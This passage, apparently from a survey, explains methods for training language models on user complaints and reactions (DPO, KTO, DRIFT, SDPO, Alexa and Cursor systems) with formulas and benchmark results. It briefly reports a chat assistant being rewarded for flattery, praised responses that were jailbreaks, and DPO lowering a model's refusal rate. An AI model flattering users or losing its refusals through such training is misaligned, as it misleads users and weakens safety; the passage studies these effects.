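Some choices involve more reflection than others. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but only the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A change that lengthens sessions while driving some users away is therefore a warning sign, as is a rise in the number of people who set themselves reminders to take a break. Real people also open apps out of habit, which the model leaves out, so even these choices need checking against what users say. (Deliberate ratings have faults of their own, since a thumbs-up can reward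 a chat assistant for flattery.)

A developer could ask a random sample of users, a day later, whether they were glad to have spent the time. Their answers would help show which behaviours go with satisfaction and which with regret, and would test whether "See less often" means what Milli, Belli and Hardt assumed. The delay should reduce the effect of a passing mood, although it also gives guilt and the wish to look good more time to affect the answers.

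## Training on the fact that a user was dissatisfied

A developer who decides to trust a complaint can train on its polarity (whether the feedback is positive or negative) and its content (what the user said was wrong). Polarity is easier to use, because the developer can train on the manager's rejected summary without knowing why she rejected it.

The obvious approach is to make the model less likely to write that summary again. But the probabilities of all possible responses have to add up to 100%, so if one falls, others must rise, and her "no" doesn't indicate which. Suppose the model would write one of four summaries, and training cuts the probability of the one she rejected from 50% to 10%. If the others grow in proportion to their original probabilities, the result is:

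| Summary | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One line per chapter (rejected) | 50% | 10% |
| One line per page | 30% | 54% |
| No figures | 15% | 27% |
| Price rise first (what she wants) | 5% | 9% |

The summary the user wants is nearly twice as likely as before, but the chance of a bad one has fallen only from 95% to 91%. Real language models are less predictable than this, because the same parameters produce every response. Training against one short summary may make other short summaries less likely, including good ones.

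### Robots that learn from takeovers

A robot can make up for this lack of direction by trial and error. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots while a person watched and took over when something went wrong. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid whatever leads to takeovers.

The researchers argue that detecting a mistake is easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver in a self-driving car who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that imitated her would learn to brake hard at the last moment rather than to avoid such situations. In one simulated task, a robot learned to hop forward with help from a supervisor that scored only about 15 on a scale where a good expert scores 100. A robot that imitated the supervisor's corrections scored 25, while one that learned from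 when the supervisor took over scored 108. After about 20 minutes with a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

The method relies on people taking over when the robot acts badly. When takeovers came at random in a pen-rotation task, the average score fell from 78 to 35. In the hopping task it fell only from 109 to 91, so the robot was evidently also learning from something else, perhaps the supervisor's own movements, which stayed in the training data.

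The robot can also try many alternatives while the supervisor watches, but the manager won't judge dozens of summaries to train a model. Developers of language models therefore usually supply examples of better responses along with the bad ones.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on preference pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal of RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training. A number β sets the cost of moving away. (It is separate from the β that measured how reliably people choose.) The policy π that best meets this goal satisfies

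r(x, y) = β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response and π_ref is the reference model. Z(x) is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when we subtract the reward of one response from that of another. Substituting this difference into the formula for preference pairs gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

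loss = −log σ(β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected))

Here the log-ratio of a response is log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The log-ratios replace the reward model.

Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen summary has a log-ratio of +1, and the rejected summary has one of −2. The model is then about 2.7 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen summary and about a seventh as likely to write the rejected one. The log-ratios differ by 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. At the start of training, when the model was identical to the reference, the loss was 0.69.

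The next update raises the log-probability of the chosen summary and lowers that of the rejected one, each with a weight of β × σ(−0.3), or 0.043. If this moves the log-ratios to +1.1 and −2.1, the loss falls from 0.554 to 0.546. If the original log-ratios were swapped, the weight would be 0.057, so DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

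The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a loss of 0.55, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen summary. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that this happens often and can do harm. They trained small models on prompts with one-word answers. When they trained one model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to about 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. The model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so training that makes "Never" less likely can also make "No" less likely.

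In a more realistic test, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses largely prevented this drop. A chosen response therefore gives the update a direction, but training may not make that response, or anything like it, more likely.

### Learning without pairs

Complaint logs rarely contain pairs. The manager rejects one summary, another user praises an email, and nobody compares two responses to the same request. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for data of this kind. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists' theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. For each example,

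loss = λ_D × (1 − σ(β × (r − z₀))) if the response was good

loss = λ_U × (1 − σ(β × (z₀ − r))) if the response was bad

where r is the response's log-ratio, z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U are weights for good and bad examples. If β is 0.1, both weights are 1 and z₀ is 0.5, then a good response with a log-ratio of +1 has a loss of 0.49 and a bad one with −2 has a loss of 0.44.

In theory, z₀ is the average log-ratio of the current model's responses, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. If training raises the probability of a good response by changing the model's behaviour everywhere, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. Generating enough responses to calculate this average would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues match each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, average the log-ratios of these pairs, and replace a negative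 average with zero. Leaving out z₀ lowered a model's score by 4.0 points on a mathematics test and 3.6 on a reasoning test.

The class weights stop the more common kind of example from dominating. The researchers recommend choosing them so that

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of good examples) / (λ_U × number of bad examples) ≤ 1.5

In WildFeedback, where labels of dissatisfaction outnumber labels of satisfaction by 12 to 5, λ_D should be between 2.4 and 3.6 if λ_U is 1. The rule slightly favours good examples because producing good responses matters most on the usual benchmarks. A developer trying to prevent toxic responses might favour the bad examples instead.

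To test how much imbalance KTO could handle, the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples and raised λ_D to 13.33. Llama-7B still did better than it did with DPO on the complete pairs. This is encouraging for anyone with many complaints and little praise, but the researchers discarded examples at random, whereas real users may praise some kinds of response much more readily than others. KTO also still needs some good examples. If these are responses to other requests, the model may learn from them to write well in general, but not what the manager's summary should have looked like.

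KTO and DPO also differ in how they treat mistaken complaints. Suppose a user complains about a good response that training has made much more likely. In DPO, a high log-ratio for the rejected response makes the update larger. In KTO, the update shrinks towards zero as the log-ratio moves far from z₀ in either direction, so the complaint has little effect. A correct complaint about a deeply ingrained fault also has little effect, a risk that Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge. *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual, builds on KTO and describes it as robust to imbalanced labels.

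### DRIFT

DPO needs a chosen response, and a complaint supplies only a rejected one. In DRIFT, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the model that is being trained writes the chosen response itself:

1. The developer collects responses that dissatisfied users and marks them as rejected.
2. The current model writes a fresh response to each of the same requests, and the developer marks it as chosen.
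3. The developer trains the model on these pairs with DPO, going through them once.
4. The updated model writes new chosen responses, while the rejected ones stay the same, and the process repeats.

The fresh responses are on-policy, meaning that the version of the model in training generated them, but the rejected ones came from whichever model the user was talking to.

For WildFeedback, Wang and colleagues used the content of complaints as well as their polarity. The model wrote each new response after reading the whole conversation, including the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. If the manager had written "Put the price rise first", the model could have used that instruction in its new response. Some of the complaint's content therefore entered the training data through the chosen response. The researchers also tried a version in which the model was given only the original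 request. After two rounds, this version scored 51.04 on the WildBench benchmark, compared with 51.69 for the full version, so the content added little by this measure.

They compared DRIFT with two other ways of building pairs:

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN | Real response that satisfied a user | Fresh response |
| Iterative DPO | Fresh response, written with the complaint in view | Fresh response, written without it |
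| DRIFT | Fresh response, written with the complaint in view | Real response that dissatisfied a user |

All three started from a model already trained on the 491 conversations in which a revision satisfied a previously dissatisfied user. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. WildBench scores responses to difficult requests from real users. AlpacaEval2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's responses to those of a fixed competitor, and its length-controlled version corrects for judges' preference for long responses.

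| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.66 | 37.69% | 39.73% |
| 491 starting pairs only | 49.11 | 42.67% | 42.06% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 37.86 | 20.56% | 29.00% |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 46.17 | 35.76% | 37.06% |
| DRIFT, two rounds | 51.69 | 46.64% | 42.72% |

In this comparison, DRIFT and iterative DPO used about 11,000 dissatisfying responses, while SPIN had about 4,000 satisfying ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the gap in scores, since DRIFT scored 51.06 on WildBench with about 4,000 examples.

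DRIFT scored highest on every measure, but much of the improvement came from the starting pairs. They account for 5 of the 9 points gained in win rate, and for 2.3 of the 3 points gained after controlling for length. On WildBench, however, DRIFT itself accounts for 2.6 of the 3 points gained. Its lead over iterative DPO on WildBench also depends on whether the model sees the complaint when it writes the fresh responses. When the model didn't see it under either method, iterative DPO scored 49.66 and DRIFT's lead shrank from 5.5 points to 1.4.

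Each model improved at first, then got worse with further rounds of training. The 7B model peaked at 52.47 on WildBench in the fourth round and fell to 51.22 in the fifth. A 14B model's win rate rose from 36.65% to 48.63% in the first round, then fell to 45.33% in the second. Gemma-3-12B, from a different model family, gained one point on WildBench in the first round and lost most of it in the second.

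Training on dissatisfaction could also make a model less safe, since some users complain when a model refuses a harmful request. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this. Attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers almost never succeeded before or after training, and toxicity scores barely changed.

### Whether the gap explains the results

The researchers attribute DRIFT's advantage to the gap between chosen and rejected responses. SPIN trains a model to imitate the satisfying responses, so the model's own responses, which SPIN uses as the rejected ones, come to resemble them. Eventually the two responses in each pair look like draws from the same distribution, and the updates mostly cancel out. In DRIFT the rejected response is fixed and the chosen one changes with the model, so the two need not become alike.

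Wang and colleagues support this with a lower bound. As in the worked example, the strength of a DPO update depends on σ(−s), where s is β times the difference in log-ratios. If σ(−s) is at least τ for a share p of the pairs, and the two responses in those pairs pull the model's parameters in directions that differ by at least Δ on average, then

average size of an update ≥ β × τ × p × Δ

The training signal then doesn't vanish, so the model keeps changing, but it may not improve. To prove improvement, the researchers assume that the chosen response is better in some minimum share of pairs, and that updates on those pairs improve the model on average. A developer would want to establish both of these assumptions. The proof also leaves out any harm from the remaining pairs. If the chosen response were better in 60% of pairs and worse by the same amount in the other 40%, the net benefit would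 be only a third of the benefit from the good pairs alone.

A vanishing gap would make the updates cancel out and the model stop changing, so it can't explain why the model's WildBench score fell by almost 11 points under SPIN. The responses the model was imitating are a likelier cause. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that SPIN settles when the model's responses match the ones supplied. In WildFeedback, those were old ChatGPT responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, scores 30.02 on WildBench, far below Qwen's 48.66 before any of this training. Qwen's average response length also fell by a third under SPIN, towards the much shorter responses typical of GPT-3.5.

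SPIN's failure on WildFeedback is poor evidence that models can learn less from satisfied users than from dissatisfied ones. A user in 2023 may have been delighted with a response that was worse than what Qwen could write before SPIN training. The method can work when the supplied responses are good enough. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it raised an older model's average score on a set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16.

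### Whether the complaints mattered

The old responses in the logs, which limited SPIN's performance, may have helped DRIFT. If Qwen usually writes better responses than the models in the logs did, its new response will tend to be better than the logged one whether or not the user complained.

Wang and colleagues' second dataset, UltraFeedback, supports this suspicion. It contains no user complaints, only GPT-4-scored responses from various models. They kept the rejected responses and replaced the chosen ones with new ones. After two rounds, the 14B model's WildBench score rose from 55.08 to 59.27, slightly above the 58.30 it reached with real complaints. The 7B model gained less than it had from complaints, and its length-controlled win rate fell below its starting value. DRIFT seems to need poor responses, but users don't have to have complained about them. A direct test would use old responses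 that drew no complaint as the rejected ones.

The question matters to a company that wants to train on complaints about its current assistant, because the rejected summary came from nearly the same model that will write the fresh one, which could easily repeat the mistake. DRIFT does not check whether the fresh response is better. Shi and colleagues examined a similar case when they built WildFeedback, having small models write one response without help and another with a summary of the user's preferences. GPT-4 judged only about half of the small models' guided responses to be better aligned with those preferences than the unguided ones, so the researchers filtered out the pairs that failed.

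GPT-4's labels of dissatisfaction are another source of error. They agreed moderately with human annotators' labels (a kappa of 0.50), although the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more (0.54). A wrong label does little damage if the fresh response is better anyway, but otherwise the model learns to avoid a response that the user liked.

Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, which can favour responses that users would not. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between the preferred and dispreferred responses in their dataset, it tended to pick the dispreferred ones. Its choices moved closer to the users' when they gave it a checklist of what each user wanted.

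## Training on what the complaint says

When the manager replies "Put the price rise first", she names the change she wants. A developer who trains only on polarity records that she disliked the summary but not what she wanted changed. This may not lose much, since DRIFT scored nearly as high on WildBench when the rewriting model couldn't see the complaint. Researchers have tried two main ways of using the complaint's wording. Some have a model rewrite the failed response and then train on the rewrite. Others work out which parts of the original response the complaint was about.

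### Rewriting the failed response

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of rewriting failed responses. They had GPT-4o-mini find requests that had led to negative feedback and write new responses. In one setting it received the request, the failed response and the user's complaint, and in another it received only the request. For comparison, it also answered randomly chosen requests, whether or not the user had complained. The researchers then trained Vicuna and Mistral, two older seven-billion-parameter models, to imitate the new responses, using 20,000 conversations per setting.

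They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench. (They used MT-Bench's judging instructions for both, so these WildBench scores aren't comparable with DRIFT's.) With conversations from WildChat, the scores were:

| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
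| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.00 | −19.01 |
| KTO on praised and criticised responses | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.29 | 11.72 |
| New responses to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.74 | 56.16 |
| New responses, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 27.97 | 51.66 |
| New responses, complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.38 | 31.80 |

Using the complaint helped both models on MT-Bench and hurt both on WildBench. Vicuna scored lower on WildBench than it had before this training, even though it was trained to imitate a better model. When the training conversations came from LMSYS, using the complaint again lowered both models' WildBench scores, while on MT-Bench it helped Vicuna slightly and made no difference to Mistral.

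Mistral's large gain on WildBench had little to do with complaints, because training it to imitate GPT-4o-mini on random requests was enough to produce the gain. Random requests gave higher WildBench scores than requests that had gone wrong, for both models and both sources of conversations, although some differences were small.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ in how fully their prompts specify what the user wants. WildBench requests are detailed and average 499 tokens, while MT-Bench questions average 92. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow detailed instructions less closely.

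Their comparisons of the responses point to a related problem with GPT-4o-mini's complaint-guided rewrites, which suited the complaint much better than they suited the original request. A reward model given only the request preferred these rewrites to the old WildChat responses 46% of the time, while it preferred responses written without the complaint 90% of the time. When the reward model was also given the complaint, the figures were 84% and 89%.

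Training then pairs such a rewrite with the original request. Suppose the manager asks for a summary, reads it, and then asks when the price rise starts. Liu and colleagues would count that second question as negative feedback. If the rewrite mostly explains the start date, a model that imitates it learns to answer "Summarise this report" with a date. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of training methods that show a model extra information, discusses this kind of failure as leakage, in which the model learns shortcuts from information it won't have later.

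Training only on whether feedback was positive or negative also gave mixed results. KTO left Vicuna almost unchanged on MT-Bench and lowered its WildBench score, but it improved Mistral on both. The praise that KTO relies on was also an unreliable signal. Liu and colleagues rated requests from 0 to 1 on qualities such as specificity, and in LMSYS the requests that led to praise averaged 0.18, against 0.31 for random ones. Many of the requests that led to praise were jailbreaks (attempts to get harmful answers), so rewarding every praised response would make harmful answers more likely.

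### Rewrites by the model in training

GPT-4o-mini was much stronger than the models that learned from it, so its responses were useful with or without a complaint. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its own responses. They paired each revision with the response it replaced, trained Llama on the pairs with DPO, and compared this method with one in which Llama answered again without seeing the feedback.

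| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Simulated WildChat users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 20.9% | 21.3 | 32.5% |
| Feedback hidden | 34.7% | 50.0 | 46.3% |
| Feedback in view | 35.2% | 51.2 | 52.0% |

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult requests. The last column shows how often a judge model, playing a particular user, preferred Llama's response to ChatGPT's. Most of the improvement came without the feedback. The content of the feedback added about one point on the general benchmarks and nearly six points where the judge took the user's history into account, which is where one would expect what a complaint says to matter most.

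A filter did much of the work. The researchers discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without filtering, the gains were only 2.5 points on the user-based evaluation and 3.3 on the general benchmarks. The reward model had learned elsewhere what good responses look like, so these users' complaints can't take all the credit. (A filter could itself learn from users. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on reactions in real conversations, without annotated preference pairs, and reports that they match or beat conventional ones.)

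To avoid training on ChatGPT's responses, the researchers replaced them with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. Some users therefore appear to complain about a response they never saw. For example, if ChatGPT had mentioned the price rise late and Llama put it first, "Put the price rise first" would ask for a change that Llama had already made.

Users also leave a lot out of their messages. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 models and privately noted what they thought of the responses. A judge model rated how well their next messages covered these reactions, and the average was 2.0 on a scale from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on rewritten responses. Its style-adjusted win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 22.5% to 43.6% when the rewrites used people's messages, and to 48.1% when they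 used the private notes. But the researchers found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and only 450 in the messages, so the extra examples may explain the notes' advantage. They also didn't test rewrites that used neither.

### Rescoring the original response

A rewrite changes many words, and only some of the changes address the complaint. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that rewriting in general also trains the model on a response the user never commented on. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) instead keeps the original response and estimates how likely the model would have been to write each token if it had seen the user's next message.

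Their method is self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher. Here one model plays both parts, but the teacher's prompt also contains the user's next message, with an instruction to use it as a guide. If x is the conversation so far, y the response and o the user's next message, token i of the response gets the score

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)]

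A positive score means that the next message makes the token more likely, and a negative score means that it makes the token less likely. SDPO then changes the model's parameters in the direction

sum over i of A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x, earlier tokens)

where ∇ log π is the direction that raises a token's log-probability fastest. The update therefore raises the probability of tokens with positive scores and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

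In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and tells the model to answer with YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

| Token | Without the complaint | With the complaint | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YES | 90% | 95% | +0.05 |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
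| is | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| wet | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Most of the blame falls on the comma, because the model should have stopped there. Once it had continued, "is wet" was a natural way to finish, whatever the user wanted. A method that used only polarity would treat the whole response as bad and could also make "YES" less likely, even though the user had asked for "YES".

The scores come from minimising a loss, which is the total, over all positions in the response, of

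KL(student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities)

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher stays fixed within each update. In the gradient of the loss, the log-ratios are the weights on the student's tokens. If the teacher gives a 95% chance of stopping after "YES", matching it raises the student's chance of stopping, so the model learns what to do instead.

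Scoring just the tokens in the response gives the right update on average only if the model being trained wrote that response. Other models wrote the responses in WildChat, so training on those logs is an approximation, and Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that it is biased.

### Results of SDPO

SDPO used 14,000 WildFeedback conversations in which the user wrote again after a response. These contained about 50,000 interactions, each with a context, a response and the user's next message. It trained on all of them without first identifying which messages were complaints.

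| Model | AlpacaEval2, length-controlled | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

IFEval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, and the hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding. Qwen3-4B improved a lot on AlpacaEval2 but did worse on hard prompts. Most of the other changes are small, and the researchers give no error margins for them. When they trained Qwen3-8B on random WildChat conversations instead, its AlpacaEval2 score rose by only 1.4 points and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

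SDPO's gains didn't come from copying ChatGPT, since training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the logged responses cut its AlpacaEval2 score from 37.9 to 18.9. But the paper doesn't report a test with users' messages shuffled between conversations, so it is hard to know how much of the gain depends on what the users wrote.

The scores do seem to respond to content in individual cases. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative scores. When another user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the scores stayed near zero. This is encouraging because changes of subject confused the dissatisfaction detectors described earlier. Still, the researchers illustrate the pattern with only 24 interactions.

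SDPO can also adapt a model to one person. Qwen3-4B learned to write for a simulated user who liked concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the untrained model's more than 85% of the time, and this rose to more than 95% after 200 interactions. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. However, Qwen3-8B played both the user and the judge. It was also told to comment only on the preferences in its profile, and few real users give such consistent feedback.

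### The claim about hidden rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that, under idealised assumptions, SDPO maximises the user's hidden reward, meaning how much she values a response. They assume that she tends to choose messages with a high reward r, much as people choose in Jeon and colleagues' formula:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) × e^(r(x, y, o))

They also assume that the model treats her message as evidence in the way Bayes' rule requires:

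π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) × p(o | x, y)

Finally, the reward of a response, r(x, y), is the average of r(x, y, o) over the messages she might send after it. Combining these, the expected log-ratio for the whole response is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

where Z makes the probabilities of her possible messages add up to one.

The assumption about Bayes' rule is hard to reconcile with how SDPO handles complaints. It implies that after reading a message, the model should favour responses that were likely to provoke it. "I said YES or NO only" is a far more likely reply to "YES, water is wet" than to "YES", so the complaint should make the long answer more probable. SDPO works in this example because the model treats the complaint as an instruction and makes the long answer less probable.

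Z is also a problem because, unlike the Z in DPO, it depends on the response and so doesn't cancel out. Suppose "thanks" and "no" are equally common messages overall, but one response gets "thanks" 90% of the time and another gets "no" 90% of the time. The expected log-ratio is 0.37 for both, even if the user much prefers the first. The derivation therefore gives little reason to expect happier users, and the case for SDPO has to rest on its results.

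### Scores and hints

Most of these studies compare using a complaint's words with ignoring them. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates a complaint's polarity from its content more cleanly. A judge model scores each user reply as +1, 0 or −1. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a short hint, and the model learns from the hint by self-distillation. The researchers simulated a student who disliked text that looked machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions a shared model needed before it satisfied each user's preference three times in a row without a reminder.

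On average it needed 10.3 sessions with scores and hints together, 14.1 with scores alone and 29.7 with hints alone. Every judged reply yields a score but only some yield a hint, which partly explains why scores did better than hints. The preferences were also easy to learn from a yes or no. For instance, the teaching assistant counted any grading under 100 tokens as insufficient. A preference for putting price changes before delivery dates would probably take longer to learn from a yes or no.

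The order reverses when the content is precise enough. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model on feedback from a separate critic model. Critiques that followed the model's reasoning step by step beat a right-or-wrong reward by 16.1 points and beat showing the teacher a correct solution by 5.3 points. The critiques lowered the probability of the tokens where the reasoning had failed and left the rest alone. Users seldom go through a response so carefully, and most complaints contain far less information.

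A short complaint may need interpreting before a model can learn from it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that raw feedback from a task isn't enough, and has the teacher first explain what caused the failure. In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) have the model write down guesses about what the user prefers, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revise them as conversations accumulate. Student and teacher both see the guesses, but only the teacher sees the next message. In tests with simulated users who gave feedback on writing style, the trained models beat their untrained versions 86% to 90% of the time, compared with 85% to 89% for self-distillation on the raw conversations. A version that also kept summaries of the conversations reached 88% to 92%.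 A person can also read the guesses to check what the model has inferred, which is hard to do from a change in its parameters.

A teacher model that sees feedback may still fail to improve its student. *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) examines models that search for information while they reason. The teacher often did better than the student, which couldn't see the feedback, but training didn't reliably close the gap, and the student began repeating templates that had little to do with the question.

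### Why the studies disagree

Liu and colleagues found that the words of a complaint could do harm, while Kleine Buening and colleagues report gains from them. Part of the conflict comes from the baselines. Kleine Buening and colleagues compare SDPO with an untrained model, and complaint-guided rewrites also improved on that baseline in six of Liu and colleagues' eight comparisons. The rewrites compare poorly with GPT-4o-mini's responses without the complaint. SDPO has no equivalent comparison, because without the user's message its teacher and student are identical and there is nothing to learn.

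The training objectives also differ. Vicuna and Mistral were trained to imitate every token of a rewrite, including anything the complaint had added that the request didn't call for. SDPO adjusts the tokens of an existing response and changes little where the complaint is irrelevant. Jin, Xu and colleagues likewise found that DPO beat plain imitation of the same rewrites. The difference in benchmarks probably matters less, because if learning from complaints always made models worse at following detailed instructions, SDPO should have lowered IFEval scores, yet they rose slightly for all four models. Newer models may also be better at interpreting complaints, and both Vicuna and Mistral date from 2023.

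To settle whether the words of a complaint help, a developer could train copies of one current model on its users' recent complaints, using imitation, DPO and SDPO. For each method, the developer would give the teacher the real complaint, a complaint from another conversation, or only a note that the user was dissatisfied. For imitation and DPO, either the model itself or a stronger one could produce the rewrites, and a further version would give the rewriter only the request. If the real complaint did no better than the note, its words would have added nothing beyond showing that the user was dissatisfied. The developer should test every copy on both short and detailed requests, and ask the people who complained to compare the new responses without knowing which copy wrote them.

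## Updating deployed products from user reactions

DRIFT and SDPO trained on old conversations, mostly with other models. A company with a live product can instead record how users react to its model, turn those reactions into rewards, update the model, test it and release it. It then repeats the process with reactions to the new version. This way the complaints are about the model being trained, but a mistake in scoring them can affect every later version.

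### Two earlier systems

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) introduces a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected training data as it talked. After each user message, a classifier estimated whether the user was satisfied. If the user seemed satisfied, the chatbot learned to imitate the message as an example of what a person would say at that point. If not, it asked "What should I have said instead?" and learned to predict the answer.

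The researchers tested how often the chatbot picked the right reply from 20 candidates. When it started with 20,000 examples of human conversation, the new data raised its accuracy from 30.3% to 39.7%. When it started with 131,000, accuracy rose only from 44.7% to 46.3%. Adding 20,000 answers to the question helped about as much as adding 60,000 ordinary messages. Retraining the chatbot halfway through collecting the answers added another 0.4 percentage points, which is weak early evidence that fresh feedback is more useful. But the users were paid crowdworkers, and people with their own work to do may be less willing to teach a chatbot.

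Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, learned without asking. If it misheard a request as "play maj and dragons" and found nothing, some customers gave up, while others tried again with "play imagine dragons". Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, describe how the system found the rephrasings that worked:

1. It grouped a customer's requests into a session if no more than 45 seconds separated each one from the next.
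2. It marked the session as a failure if the customer interrupted the last response or gave up after an error, and as a success otherwise.
3. It converted each request into a structured interpretation, such as "play the album Despicable Me", so that it could pool different wordings.
4. Using three months of logs from millions of customers, it counted how often each interpretation led to another one, to success or to failure.
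5. For each failing interpretation, it scored every possible replacement:

score = chance of success straight after the replacement × expected number of visits to it, starting from the failing interpretation

The score comes from an absorbing Markov chain, a random walk that stops when it reaches success or failure. In the paper's example, a failing interpretation never led directly to success. Of the four recorded steps from it, one repeated it, one ended in failure and two went to other interpretations, which eventually led to "play despicable me" and succeeded. Excluding the repeat, two of the three paths succeeded, so "play despicable me" scores 2/3 as a replacement, compared with 0 for the original.

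Alexa then silently replaced the failing request whenever a customer made it. Amazon updated its list of replacements daily and blocked any that did significantly worse than leaving the request alone. It also ran an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest. The replacements reduced the rate of defective responses by more than 30%. Three months after release, about 12 replacements significantly improved results for every one that significantly worsened them.

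One of the bad replacements turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne". Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that such errors happen when a request has often failed and users have asked for something similar instead. Because the system counted any session without an obvious failure as a success, it couldn't distinguish a user who had corrected a request from one who had settled for another album.

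Replacements also change the evidence that later versions learn from. If Alexa plays Imagine Dragons on the first attempt, customers stop rephrasing. If a customer says "stop", she may be objecting to the replacement rather than to her original request. In *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) argue that ignoring this leads to both false alarms and missed errors over time. They report that a model accounting for its own replacements reduced defects by up to 31%.

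### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Alexa's replacements were entries in a database, which Amazon could delete one by one. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, changes the model itself. It started with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, then

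expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

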